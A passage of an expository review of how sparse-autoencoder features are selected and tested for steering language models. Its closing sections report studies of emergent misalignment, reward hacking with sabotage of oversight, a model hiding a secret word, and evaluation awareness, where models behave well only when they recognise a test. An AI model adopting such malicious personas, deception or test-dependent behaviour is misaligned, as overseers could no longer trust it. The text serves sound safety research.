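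Unlike the output score, token confidence does not depend on which tokens become more likely. A feature that makes the model almost certain to start a new line could rank near the top by token confidence and have an output score of zero. In the chatbot search, token confidence might therefore select a formatting feature, and the output score feature 5127.

Wang and colleagues scored steering on the AxBench scale from 0 to 2, averaged over many SAEs for each model:

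| Selection rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both rules kept the same number of features in the comparison, so their scores differ because they kept different ones. By these averages, selecting by token confidence does 41%, 37% and 13% better than selecting by the output score. The paper's headline figure is 52.5%, perhaps because it averages the percentage gains of individual SAEs. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because, for each SAE, the researchers steered with several subsets of the features ranked by token confidence and kept the best subset. This favours their own rule unless the final scores come from fresh data.

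### Which autoencoder to search

Before ranking features, the analyst has to choose an SAE. An obvious criterion is how well its features can be explained, and Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more explainable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on the three models, using five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could predict features' activations from written explanations, and how well 100 randomly chosen features worked for steering.

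Kendall's rank correlation between SAEs' explanation scores and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with better explanations was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative in the two densest groups, but each group had only 15 SAEs.

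These figures describe whole SAEs. They don't show how often a well-explained feature steers better than a poorly explained one from the same dictionary.

Wang and colleagues also report that the relationship disappears once they select good steering features. But in that analysis they correlate interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected features.

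An analyst might instead choose the SAE with the best benchmark results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that some scores from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs, are too noisy for this. Chanin scored one SAE five times on each test, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for noise to be an unlikely explanation. The threshold was 0.016 for automatic explanations, where the average score was 0.839, but 0.083 for one of the tests that delete features, where the average was only 0.094.

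In the comparison discussed under retraining, the SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues built from the most stable features scored only 0.011 and 0.017 lower than an ordinary one on two tests that delete features. Both gaps are below Chanin's thresholds for tests of this kind, which run from about 0.03 to 0.09, so they may be noise. However, Chanin measured those thresholds on a different SAE.

The benchmark is even less helpful for choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE type with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. If an analyst trains each variant once and searches the winner for features, the training seed in effect determines which dictionary they search.

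Chanin did not examine steering scores like those Wang and colleagues used. Noise in either of two scores usually pulls their correlation toward zero, so the true correlation between interpretability and steering may be somewhat stronger than 0.30. The explanation scores varied little in Chanin's test, so they are probably not the main source of that noise.

### Layer, strength and context

Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's feature work using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When steered with a coffee feature from layer 18 at strength 2, it wrote about coffee. The researchers then tested the effect of slightly different choices.

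The first of these choices is which layer to search. More than 150 features across the 32 layers have "coffee" in their labels. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee", yet they activate differently on the same text and have different effects on the output. Ronge and colleagues got the best results from steering middle layers, while steering early layers produced chaotic output and steering late layers had little effect. Arad and colleagues, working with Gemma 2, found the highest output scores in the last third of the model, so an analyst following their paper would search different layers from one following Ronge and colleagues.

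Choosing a feature within a layer is no easier. Layer 18 alone has five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues picked ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on all the terms. The matching feature was the most active one in only two of the five groups of terms. Activation also depends on context. The feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" does not activate on the word "coffee" alone, but it does on "cup of coffee", and equally on "cup of poison". An analyst could therefore shortlist or miss this feature depending on whether the example texts contain single words or whole phrases.

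The apparent effect of a feature can change with steering strength. A layer-15 feature about coffee and health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at strength 5. At 6 and 8 the model named a cup of hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. With the only tennis feature in layer 16, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. The researchers steered with a feature for regret at strength 10 and one for hypothetical statements at 15. A search that tests every feature at strength 2 could miss features like these.

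The Eiffel Tower Llama, an attempt to recreate Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an open Llama model and the Eiffel Tower, also found only a narrow range of workable strengths. If the range is narrow and differs between features, which feature performs best can depend on the spacing of the strengths an analyst tries. The chatbot's analyst tried −4, −8 and −16. If feature 211 works best at −11, this grid misses its best setting, but another analyst's grid might include it.

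Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples and did not measure how common they are. They also generated text by random sampling with a fixed seed, so a very small push can change one sampled word from "baseball" to "soccer", even if the feature has nothing to do with soccer. Repeating each prompt with a few dozen seeds would show which of the odd results are due to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the three features with the same label, because their activations involve no random sampling.

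### Running every defensible analysis

All these studies vary a few choices at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven at once, but studied circuits instead of features. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that is supposed to account for a particular behaviour. The choices included the search method, how to disable connections and how to measure success. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was the kind of sentence completion Khera used, in which John gives a drink to Mary.

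This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. With $n_c$ circuits leading to claim $c$ and $N$ circuits in total, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Disagreement among the analyses was 73.2%. The most common claim, made by 41% of them, was that the circuit was large and mainly in early layers. The second most common, made by 28%, was that it was small and mainly in late layers. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but requiring every analysis to use the same one lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

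Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the searches find something real.

The 73% figure doesn't transfer to steering features. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and a circuit search chooses among subsets of 32,491 connections, which allows vastly more answers than choosing a feature from a dictionary. A steering search also ends with a test that eliminates many bad candidates. But the same measure can easily be used for steering features. It gives 87% disagreement among the ten agents' choices for Portuguese, and 100% if we count only the three features that steer, although those three have nearly the same effects.

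The chatbot's analyst could run this check on the 64 analyses given by two options at each of six steps. Suppose 40 of them end in feature 5127, 16 in feature 211 and 8 in feature 9040. Most analyses end in 5127, yet two chosen at random end in different features 54% of the time. Most of the work is computation on activations the analyst already has, and a language model with a fixed prompt can judge the labels. The analyst should then steer with all three features on the same new prompts. If 5127 and 211 reduce apologies equally well, the company can use either, but the analyst has no basis for calling 5127 the model's apology feature.

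## Is the effect specific to the feature, and does its label fit?

Any large enough push to a model's activations changes what it writes. If steering with feature 5127 lowers the number of apologetic replies on forty new prompts from 28 to 6, part of that drop may come from the push itself. A random vector of the same length might lower the number nearly as much, so the analyst needs controls. Controls can't show whether the feature's label, "expressions of apology", is right, because an effect can be specific to one feature and still have little to do with its label.

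### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it has learned. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three kinds that had to keep some of their random starting weights:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active.
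- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.

The paper's main claim is that these baselines match trained SAEs. On interpretability, which is how often a language model can tell from a feature's description whether a passage activates it, the baselines score 0.87 and the trained SAEs score 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how well the single best feature detects a concept, they score 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. On causal editing, they score 0.73 and 0.72. An edit succeeds if it changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

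No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The following are averages over three seeds for one SAE type at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline result uses the best baseline for each test, which slightly favors the baselines because the best score may be partly luck. Across all the models, layers and SAE types compared using three seeds, the trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two are equal, because a comparison with only three seeds can miss a real difference.

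The Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions are also not entirely random, because training can turn them. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, while a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions rarely gets above 0.06. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lets such a direction reach only 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. An SAE can evidently do well on this test with directions that are far from the concepts.

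An SAE can also reconstruct its input well without learning the right features. The same researchers built synthetic data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Sparse probing resembles the first half of a steering search because it picks the feature whose activations best separate two groups of texts. Guessing scores 0.50, the best of the Frozen Encoder's 73,728 largely random activation patterns scores 0.64, and the best trained feature scores 0.72. An analyst could therefore use selection alone to find a fairly good detector for many concepts in a dictionary whose encoder learned almost nothing.

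The results are weaker evidence about steering. The editing test trains a mask that chooses which features to copy from one text to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The mask can combine many features, rather than adding one feature's direction to the activations. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder, the only baseline with fully random directions, scored 0.55, so its edits achieved little. At the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which leaves almost no editing effect to compare. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Some measures do detect learning. Seed stability, for example, mostly disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights.

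### What a control has to match

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, compared steering with features to steering along random directions. They fine-tuned three models on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then looked for features that would stop the models from reproducing these details. Three layers in each model and four kinds of data gave 36 cases. In each case, they tried strongly active features on ten invented patients and chose the one that most reduced the log-probability of the correct details. They then measured its effect on 50 other patients, using nine wordings of the prompt.

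At each token, the intervention subtracts twice the feature's contribution to the activation. The control pushes equally hard at the same tokens, but in a random direction $r$ of length 1:

$$x_{\text{feature}} = x - 2\,z_f(x)\,d_f, \qquad x_{\text{control}} = x - 2\,\lVert z_f(x)\,d_f\rVert\, r$$

The random direction stays the same throughout a text, as the feature's direction does. If the random direction changed from token to token, its effects might partly cancel out.

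Seventeen of the 36 features worked by the usual standard, a sufficient drop in log-probability. Lee and colleagues then also required that the correct tokens fall in the model's ranking of likely next tokens, and that both effects be at least five times as large as the control's. Only one feature, for names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, passed. Lowering the required ratio from five to two raised the number to three.

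A random direction may disrupt the model simply because it is almost at right angles to everything the model normally represents. So for four of the features that target names, Lee and colleagues added a second control, which replaces $r$ with the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. The table shows the change in average log-probability, where −1 means a typical token becomes about 37% as likely as before.

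| Case | Chosen feature | 20 other features (mean ± standard deviation) | Others with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.007 ± 0.014 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −1.04 ± 0.30 | 2 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −6.60 ± 3.48 | 14 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −9.10 ± 6.38 | 20 |

The choice of control can reverse the conclusion about whether an effect is specific to the chosen feature. At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had more than twice the effect of a fully random direction, but a smaller effect than most other features in the dictionary.

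Lee and colleagues also checked the interventions for side effects. The Qwen intervention reduced accuracy on four-option medical exam questions from 57% to 23.5%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The feature at layer 16 of Llama caused no such drop. It also serves as a positive control because it shows that the requirements can be met.

Another experiment in the same paper is less convincing. Lee and colleagues chose 150 candidate features by how often they were active just before the private details. They deleted each one and found that 97% had effects indistinguishable from that of deleting a random direction. But they compared how much of the model's memory remained after each deletion, and called two results indistinguishable unless one was at least twice the other. If deleting the random direction does nothing, a feature whose deletion removes 40% of the memory still counts as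 no better than random.

### The best of many random directions

An average random direction is a fair control for a feature chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues selected each feature through a search on the first ten patients, but did not select their random controls this way. Measuring the effect on new patients removes the advantage that came from noise in the search. But random directions also differ in their real effects, so the strongest of ten will usually still be stronger than average on new prompts.

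A selection-matched control gives the random directions the same chance. It searches equally many of them with the same selection rule, then compares the winner with the reported feature on the same held-out prompts. In the Qwen case, the 20 other features averaged −1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and two of them beat the chosen feature's −1.38. If their effects roughly follow a bell curve and the search reliably finds the strongest, the comparison depends on how many candidates there were:

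| Candidates searched | Average effect of the best random one | Chance that it beats the chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.04 | 10% |
| 5 | −1.39 | 41% |
| 10 | −1.50 | 65% |
| 20 | −1.60 | 88% |

In the last column, each random candidate has an assumed one-in-ten chance of beating the chosen feature, a rough estimate from only 20 directions. Even so, a feature that beats 90% of the controls is unremarkable if it was the best of ten candidates. This problem does not affect the layer-16 feature in Llama. With a spread of 0.014, even the best of all 32,768 features in a dictionary would reach only about −0.07, unless a few others also carry information about names.

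The chatbot's analyst could run this control on the second half of the search, which tests ten shortlisted features at three strengths. For each control search, the analyst draws ten random directions, tries them at the same strengths on the tuning prompts, and tests the best of the 30 combinations on the confirmation prompts. If feature 5127 outperforms the best combination from each of 19 such searches, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 100 tuning prompts and 400 confirmation prompts, the 19 searches require about 65,000 replies.

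To match the first half, in which the analyst ranks 16,384 features by their activations and reads the labels, we need a random dictionary, and a Frozen Decoder would work. Its directions are random, but the analyst can still rank its features by their activations and a language model can still label them, so the whole search can run on it unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The Soft-Frozen version would be a poor choice, because training has partly fitted its directions to the concepts.

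### Random groups of features

When a claim concerns a group of features, the controls should be groups too. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used group controls in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. They gave Qwen3-4B 100 prompts containing a secret word and an instruction to hide it, and counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld the word. They traced connections from words such as "hidden", steering along the way, and listed 112 features that could flip an answer. Their target group was the ten that appeared in the most prompts.

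For comparison, the researchers drew 100 random groups of ten from the rest of the list and steered with each group on the same prompts. The results form a null distribution, which shows how well a group does if its members aren't special. With 100 groups, the p-value can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01, but the paper reports p < 0.001, which would take at least 1,000 groups. A second test has the same problem. It compares the two most connected features with 28 other pairs, so its p-value can't be lower than about 0.03.

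The choice of control groups matters more than the exact p-value. The researchers steered by adding or subtracting five times a feature's existing activation, which does nothing where the feature is inactive. They had chosen the target features for appearing most often, in 55 to 95 of the 100 prompts, so steering many of the controls could affect fewer prompts. The test therefore compares common secrecy features with rarer features that had also flipped answers before, rather than with arbitrary features.

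A better control would draw many random sets of 112 features from the whole transcoder and take the ten most frequent from each.

The effects were also less specific than the comparison suggests. Turning the ten features down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Turning them up made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Because steering in either direction can make the model reveal the word, some of the effect may come from disrupting the model's ability to follow its instructions.

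### Features for reasoning, or for the words that go with it

None of these controls tests whether a feature's label fits. Ma and colleagues tested the labels of features that supposedly represent reasoning. They compared step-by-step solutions with ordinary web text in 22 configurations, covering six models and two collections of reasoning texts. In nearly every configuration, they selected the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$. Each feature also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test, so chance doesn't explain why these features were more active on the reasoning texts.

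A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both hard mathematics problems and general questions. For six layers of the Gemma 3 models, the researchers compared the top 100 features from a set of each, but only 11 to 32 features appeared on both lists.

Ma and colleagues tested whether individual words activate the features. They identified the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into 500 passages of web text, each 64 tokens long, and compared these with 500 unaltered passages. Token injection significantly increased the activation of 45–90% of the features in the 14 main configurations, and 43–96% across all 22 configurations.

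These figures include increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Large increases, of at least 0.8, occurred for 23–66% of features in the main configurations but for at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models. The researchers tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest result, which favours finding an effect. But the samples are large enough that, even with eight attempts, an increase of 0.2 would appear by chance for fewer than 1% of features.

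Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. They model the activation on a reasoning text as a constant cue, such as the word "wait", plus everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction, and $g$ is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions. Minimising the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations' sizes then has a simple solution. It moves every coordinate $x_i$ of $h$ toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that are smaller than that:

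$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue always has a coordinate of 1, so its feature has an activation of 0.75. The varying part is equally strong overall, but it is spread over many directions:

| Directions in the varying part | Typical size in each | Share of squared size that survives |
|---|---|---|
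| 4 | 0.50 | 42% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.2% |

The theorem states this in general. With $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$, the surviving share is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Unlike feature absorption, this doesn't require one concept to be a special case of another.

The result assumes that the varying part spreads evenly. If reasoning consists largely of recurring steps, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, each text will have large values in a few directions, and the SAE can keep those. The effect is also weaker for TopK SAEs. With 64 active features and 4,000 directions, the paper's bound allows up to 32% of the varying part to survive. Ma and colleagues call the model simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

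### Testing the test

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on features that did not respond to token injection. They showed Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the texts and tokens that activated a feature and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first contained the pattern but no reasoning, and succeeded if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum. The second paraphrased a reasoning text, and succeeded if the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. Gemini wrote up to five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each kind had succeeded. It then judged the feature.

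Gemini evaluated 248 features in the main configurations and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Feature 13118 in Gemma 3 4B is typical. It fires on passages that break a calculation into steps, but also on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, as long as they contain words such as "separately" and "individually". It did not fire when Gemini explained the same shortcuts for multiplying large numbers without those words.

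A result of 0 out of 248 is striking, but the definition of a genuine feature is strict. The feature must respond to reasoning under any rewording that preserves the logic, and must not respond to typical reasoning phrases in other texts. If a feature responded to 90% of paraphrased reasoning texts, Gemini would still have an 89% chance of finding at least three failures in 50 attempts. Many useful labels would fail by this standard, including some for features that nobody disputes.

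Ma and colleagues also didn't run the test on a feature whose label is known to be correct. Without this positive control, readers can't tell how often the procedure would reject a correct label. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and judged the features, and some of its paraphrases seem to lose the reasoning. In one case, the original passages work through a question step by step in the first person, while the paraphrase only lists the benefits of machine learning for healthcare. A feature that does detect reasoning could reasonably not activate on that paraphrase.

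Ma and colleagues did not run this second test on the features that responded to token injection, which were most of the candidates in most configurations. They acknowledge that such features could also respond to reasoning, and that a model could represent reasoning through many features together, which tests of single features would miss.

Their evidence is therefore much stronger against the label "reasoning" for individual features than against the idea that SAEs capture reasoning at all.

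For a claim about one feature, reporting how often it fires on each kind of sentence would be more informative than a verdict on whether its label fits. The chatbot's analyst could collect 50 apologies that avoid the word "sorry" and 50 sentences that use it without apologising. If feature 5127 fires on 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, "expressions of apology" is a good label with known exceptions. If the numbers are reversed, the feature detects the word "sorry". People should write or check the sentences, because a language model asked to avoid the word might remove the apology too.

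### Steering with the top three

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three features that ranked highest on the mathematics texts. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and tested the model on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark.

| Steering | Correct on AIME | Correct on GPQA |
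|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Only feature 578 fits the abstract's description of these changes as minimal. Feature 1053 reduced accuracy on GPQA by 24 points, about six standard errors, to 13.6%. This is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

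The experiment is too small to support a general conclusion about steering. It uses one steering strength and three top-ranked features, and Liu and colleagues found that top-ranked features are often not the best ones to steer with. Higher accuracy wouldn't have confirmed the label either. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature that detects "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then check its work because checking usually follows the word in its training data. Lower accuracy is equally hard to interpret, because the researchers didn't steer with random directions of the same length, and steering that strongly in any direction might damage the model's answers.

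## Three safety claims that rest on selected features

Steering results matter most when people use them to judge whether a model is safe. Researchers have used a few selected features to explain why some models turn malicious, to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and to argue that models may be dishonest when they deny being conscious. Each of the original studies found its features by searching a large SAE dictionary, and none reports looking for them in a retrained SAE.

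### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect became known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause inside the model. They fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o, one on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

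The researchers then searched an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training.

| Stage of the search | Features kept | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activations before and after fine-tuning | 1,000 | Largest average increase across the nine copies |
| Steer the original GPT-4o at one strength | 40 | Most malicious answers |
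| Steer at up to 15 strengths | 10 | Most malicious answers at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less |

All three stages used the same 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The reported effects were measured on these prompts too, so they are subject to the winner's curse, though the resulting bias is probably small. Copies of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on correct data scored exactly zero on the 44 prompts, so malicious answers very rarely arise by chance, and a useless feature is unlikely to score high. The researchers also set each feature's strength by a coherence limit rather than choosing the strength that gave the most malicious answers. A more serious concern is that the selected features may work well on these prompts but have weaker effects on others.

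Each feature's number is its rank by activation increase. The ten features on the final list are numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, an average of 229. For ten features drawn at random from the 1,000, the average rank would be about 500, with a standard deviation of about 91. Features that fine-tuning amplified more were therefore more likely to steer well, although none of the nine most amplified features are on the final list. The strongest feature on the list is number 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

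Three further results are hard to explain as luck with the 44 prompts. The first is that steering worked in both directions. The researchers chose the final features because steering toward them made the original model worse, then found that steering against them made the misaligned copies better. They list both effects as selection criteria in their general outline, but mention only the first in their detailed account of the search. If the detailed account is complete, the second effect was not used to choose the features, so it was a new test of them.

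They also repeated the activation ranking without the 44 prompts, using 100 examples from each of the nine training sets. The four strongest finalists ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million features, and eight of the ten finalists ranked in the top 1,000. They used the same fine-tuned models, so this shows only that the shortlist doesn't depend on one set of texts.

The best evidence on new prompts comes from an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat on automatic tests. The resulting model scored zero on the 44 prompts, but it was more likely than an honestly trained copy to pretend it had used tools it lacked, to sabotage oversight and to invent facts about recent events. The toxic persona feature was also more active in it. Steering the original GPT-4o with that feature increased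 sabotage and invented facts, but not false claims about tools. The researchers had chosen the feature on other prompts and for another kind of behaviour, so these count as three held-out tests, of which the feature passed two. Two more features, for deception and for descriptions of crimes, raised all three scores, but the researchers had used the same tests to help pick them.

The label also has unusually good support. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules, tell the model to play a character who has no rules. The feature's peak activation separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. Steering with the feature also made the original model better at predicting the bad advice in the training sets and, in almost every field, worse at predicting the good advice, which would explain why training on bad advice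 amplifies the feature.

The main gap is that the appendix on the SAE describes no control for the effect of steering itself, such as steering with random directions or randomly drawn features. The researchers used random features only to check how similar the finalists' directions are to each other. They already had much of the data for a control, because they steered with 960 other candidates at the same strength as the top 40. The distribution of those 960 scores would show how exceptional the finalists are.

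### The same search in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran the missing control in openly available models. They fine-tuned two Gemma models, a Llama model and a Qwen model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that features for medicine or law would cancel out. They ranked features by amplification on 44 prompts, kept the top 200 per field, read their descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model. To test steering, they scored 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. The prompts and questions both come from Betley and colleagues, so they may overlap.

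Steering with about a fifth of the candidate features made a model malicious. Steering with the strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B for harmful jailbreak characters, produced malicious answers 62% of the time, with 10% or less of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on bad advice had produced malicious answers at most 35% of the time.

For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features drawn from the same pool of amplified features. They tried several strengths for each and applied the same coherence limit. The table gives the average of the random features' best rates. The last column is 50 times that average, which is the highest rate any single random feature can have reached.

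| Model | Chosen features, average | Random features, average | Limit for the best random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% | about 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% | about 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% | about 10% |

In Gemma 2, three of the chosen features exceeded 30%. The best of 50 random features can't have come close, so a selection-matched control would lead to the same conclusion there.

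The choice of features was partly reproducible across research groups. Using a different selection method, Arditi and Chen had also found three of the four Llama features that worked, and one Qwen feature. But Arditi and Chen had trained the SAEs that Vetter and colleagues searched, so the overlap doesn't measure seed stability.

Other parts of OpenAI's account held up less well. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the feature that was best at making the model malicious did not reliably repair the misaligned copies. How much a feature's activation increased didn't predict how well it steered, perhaps because the comparison included only features from the top 200. The three strongest Gemma 2 features also produced different kinds of malice on the same prompt, from fantasies of being worshipped to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, so it is hard to call any of them the model's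 misaligned persona.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for web pages that strongly activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages didn't reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on text that strongly activates a persona feature is therefore not enough to make a model malicious.

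### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test. On 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, known as honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. In section 7.6 of its *System Card* (2025) for the model, Anthropic investigates whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the tests.

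The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared an early post-training version with the final one and listed the ten features whose activation had increased most on each of several sets of test scenarios. They chose four features from these lists, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They measured activations on the honeypots using the prompts alone, so the increases there can't simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests.

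The lists alone don't determine the four features, which left the researchers plenty of room for judgement. Across the four sets of misbehaviour scenarios, a feature for sexual role-play made the top ten three times, but the researchers didn't count it as related to evaluation awareness. They did count "Fictional content and entities", which made the top ten once. Both decisions are reasonable given the labels.

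Anthropic added six more features by what it calls ad hoc methods, such as looking for features that are active when the model writes that it is being tested. One is labeled "living in a simulation or dream". For comparison, Anthropic built four vectors without the SAE. One is the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic then steered against all 14 directions.

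| Test | Remarks on being tested, unsteered | Misbehaviour when steered | Misbehaviour by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | a few percent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | not given |

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in any of the three tests. On the honeypots, every direction reduced how often the model remarked on being tested. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen ones, reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. Each group had ten features, so both had the same number of chances to produce a high score. The control is less suitable for the four vectors built from sentences, because the researchers didn't scale those to the same length. They also tuned the steering strengths to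 make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the output, and don't report checking those strengths on new prompts.

The figures for individual directions are imprecise. If all 14 had a true misbehaviour rate of 5% and their noise were independent, the highest of the 14 rates measured on 100 prompts would be about 9% by chance. The experiment therefore can't show which direction matters most. It also can't distinguish a direction that caused one bad action in 100 from one with no effect.

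The feature labelled as fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud", and many honeypots invite the model to delete evidence or falsify records. Steering against the feature might therefore stop the model from noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it notices the test. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the directions encode ethics but can't rule this out. Two of its results support that view. Steering never caused misbehaviour in the financial-crimes scenarios. In a longer test conversation, the steered model wrote that training on forbidden user data violated the stated policy and then did it anyway, so it had recognised the violation. Steering may also have just made the model more careless, as Anthropic notes.

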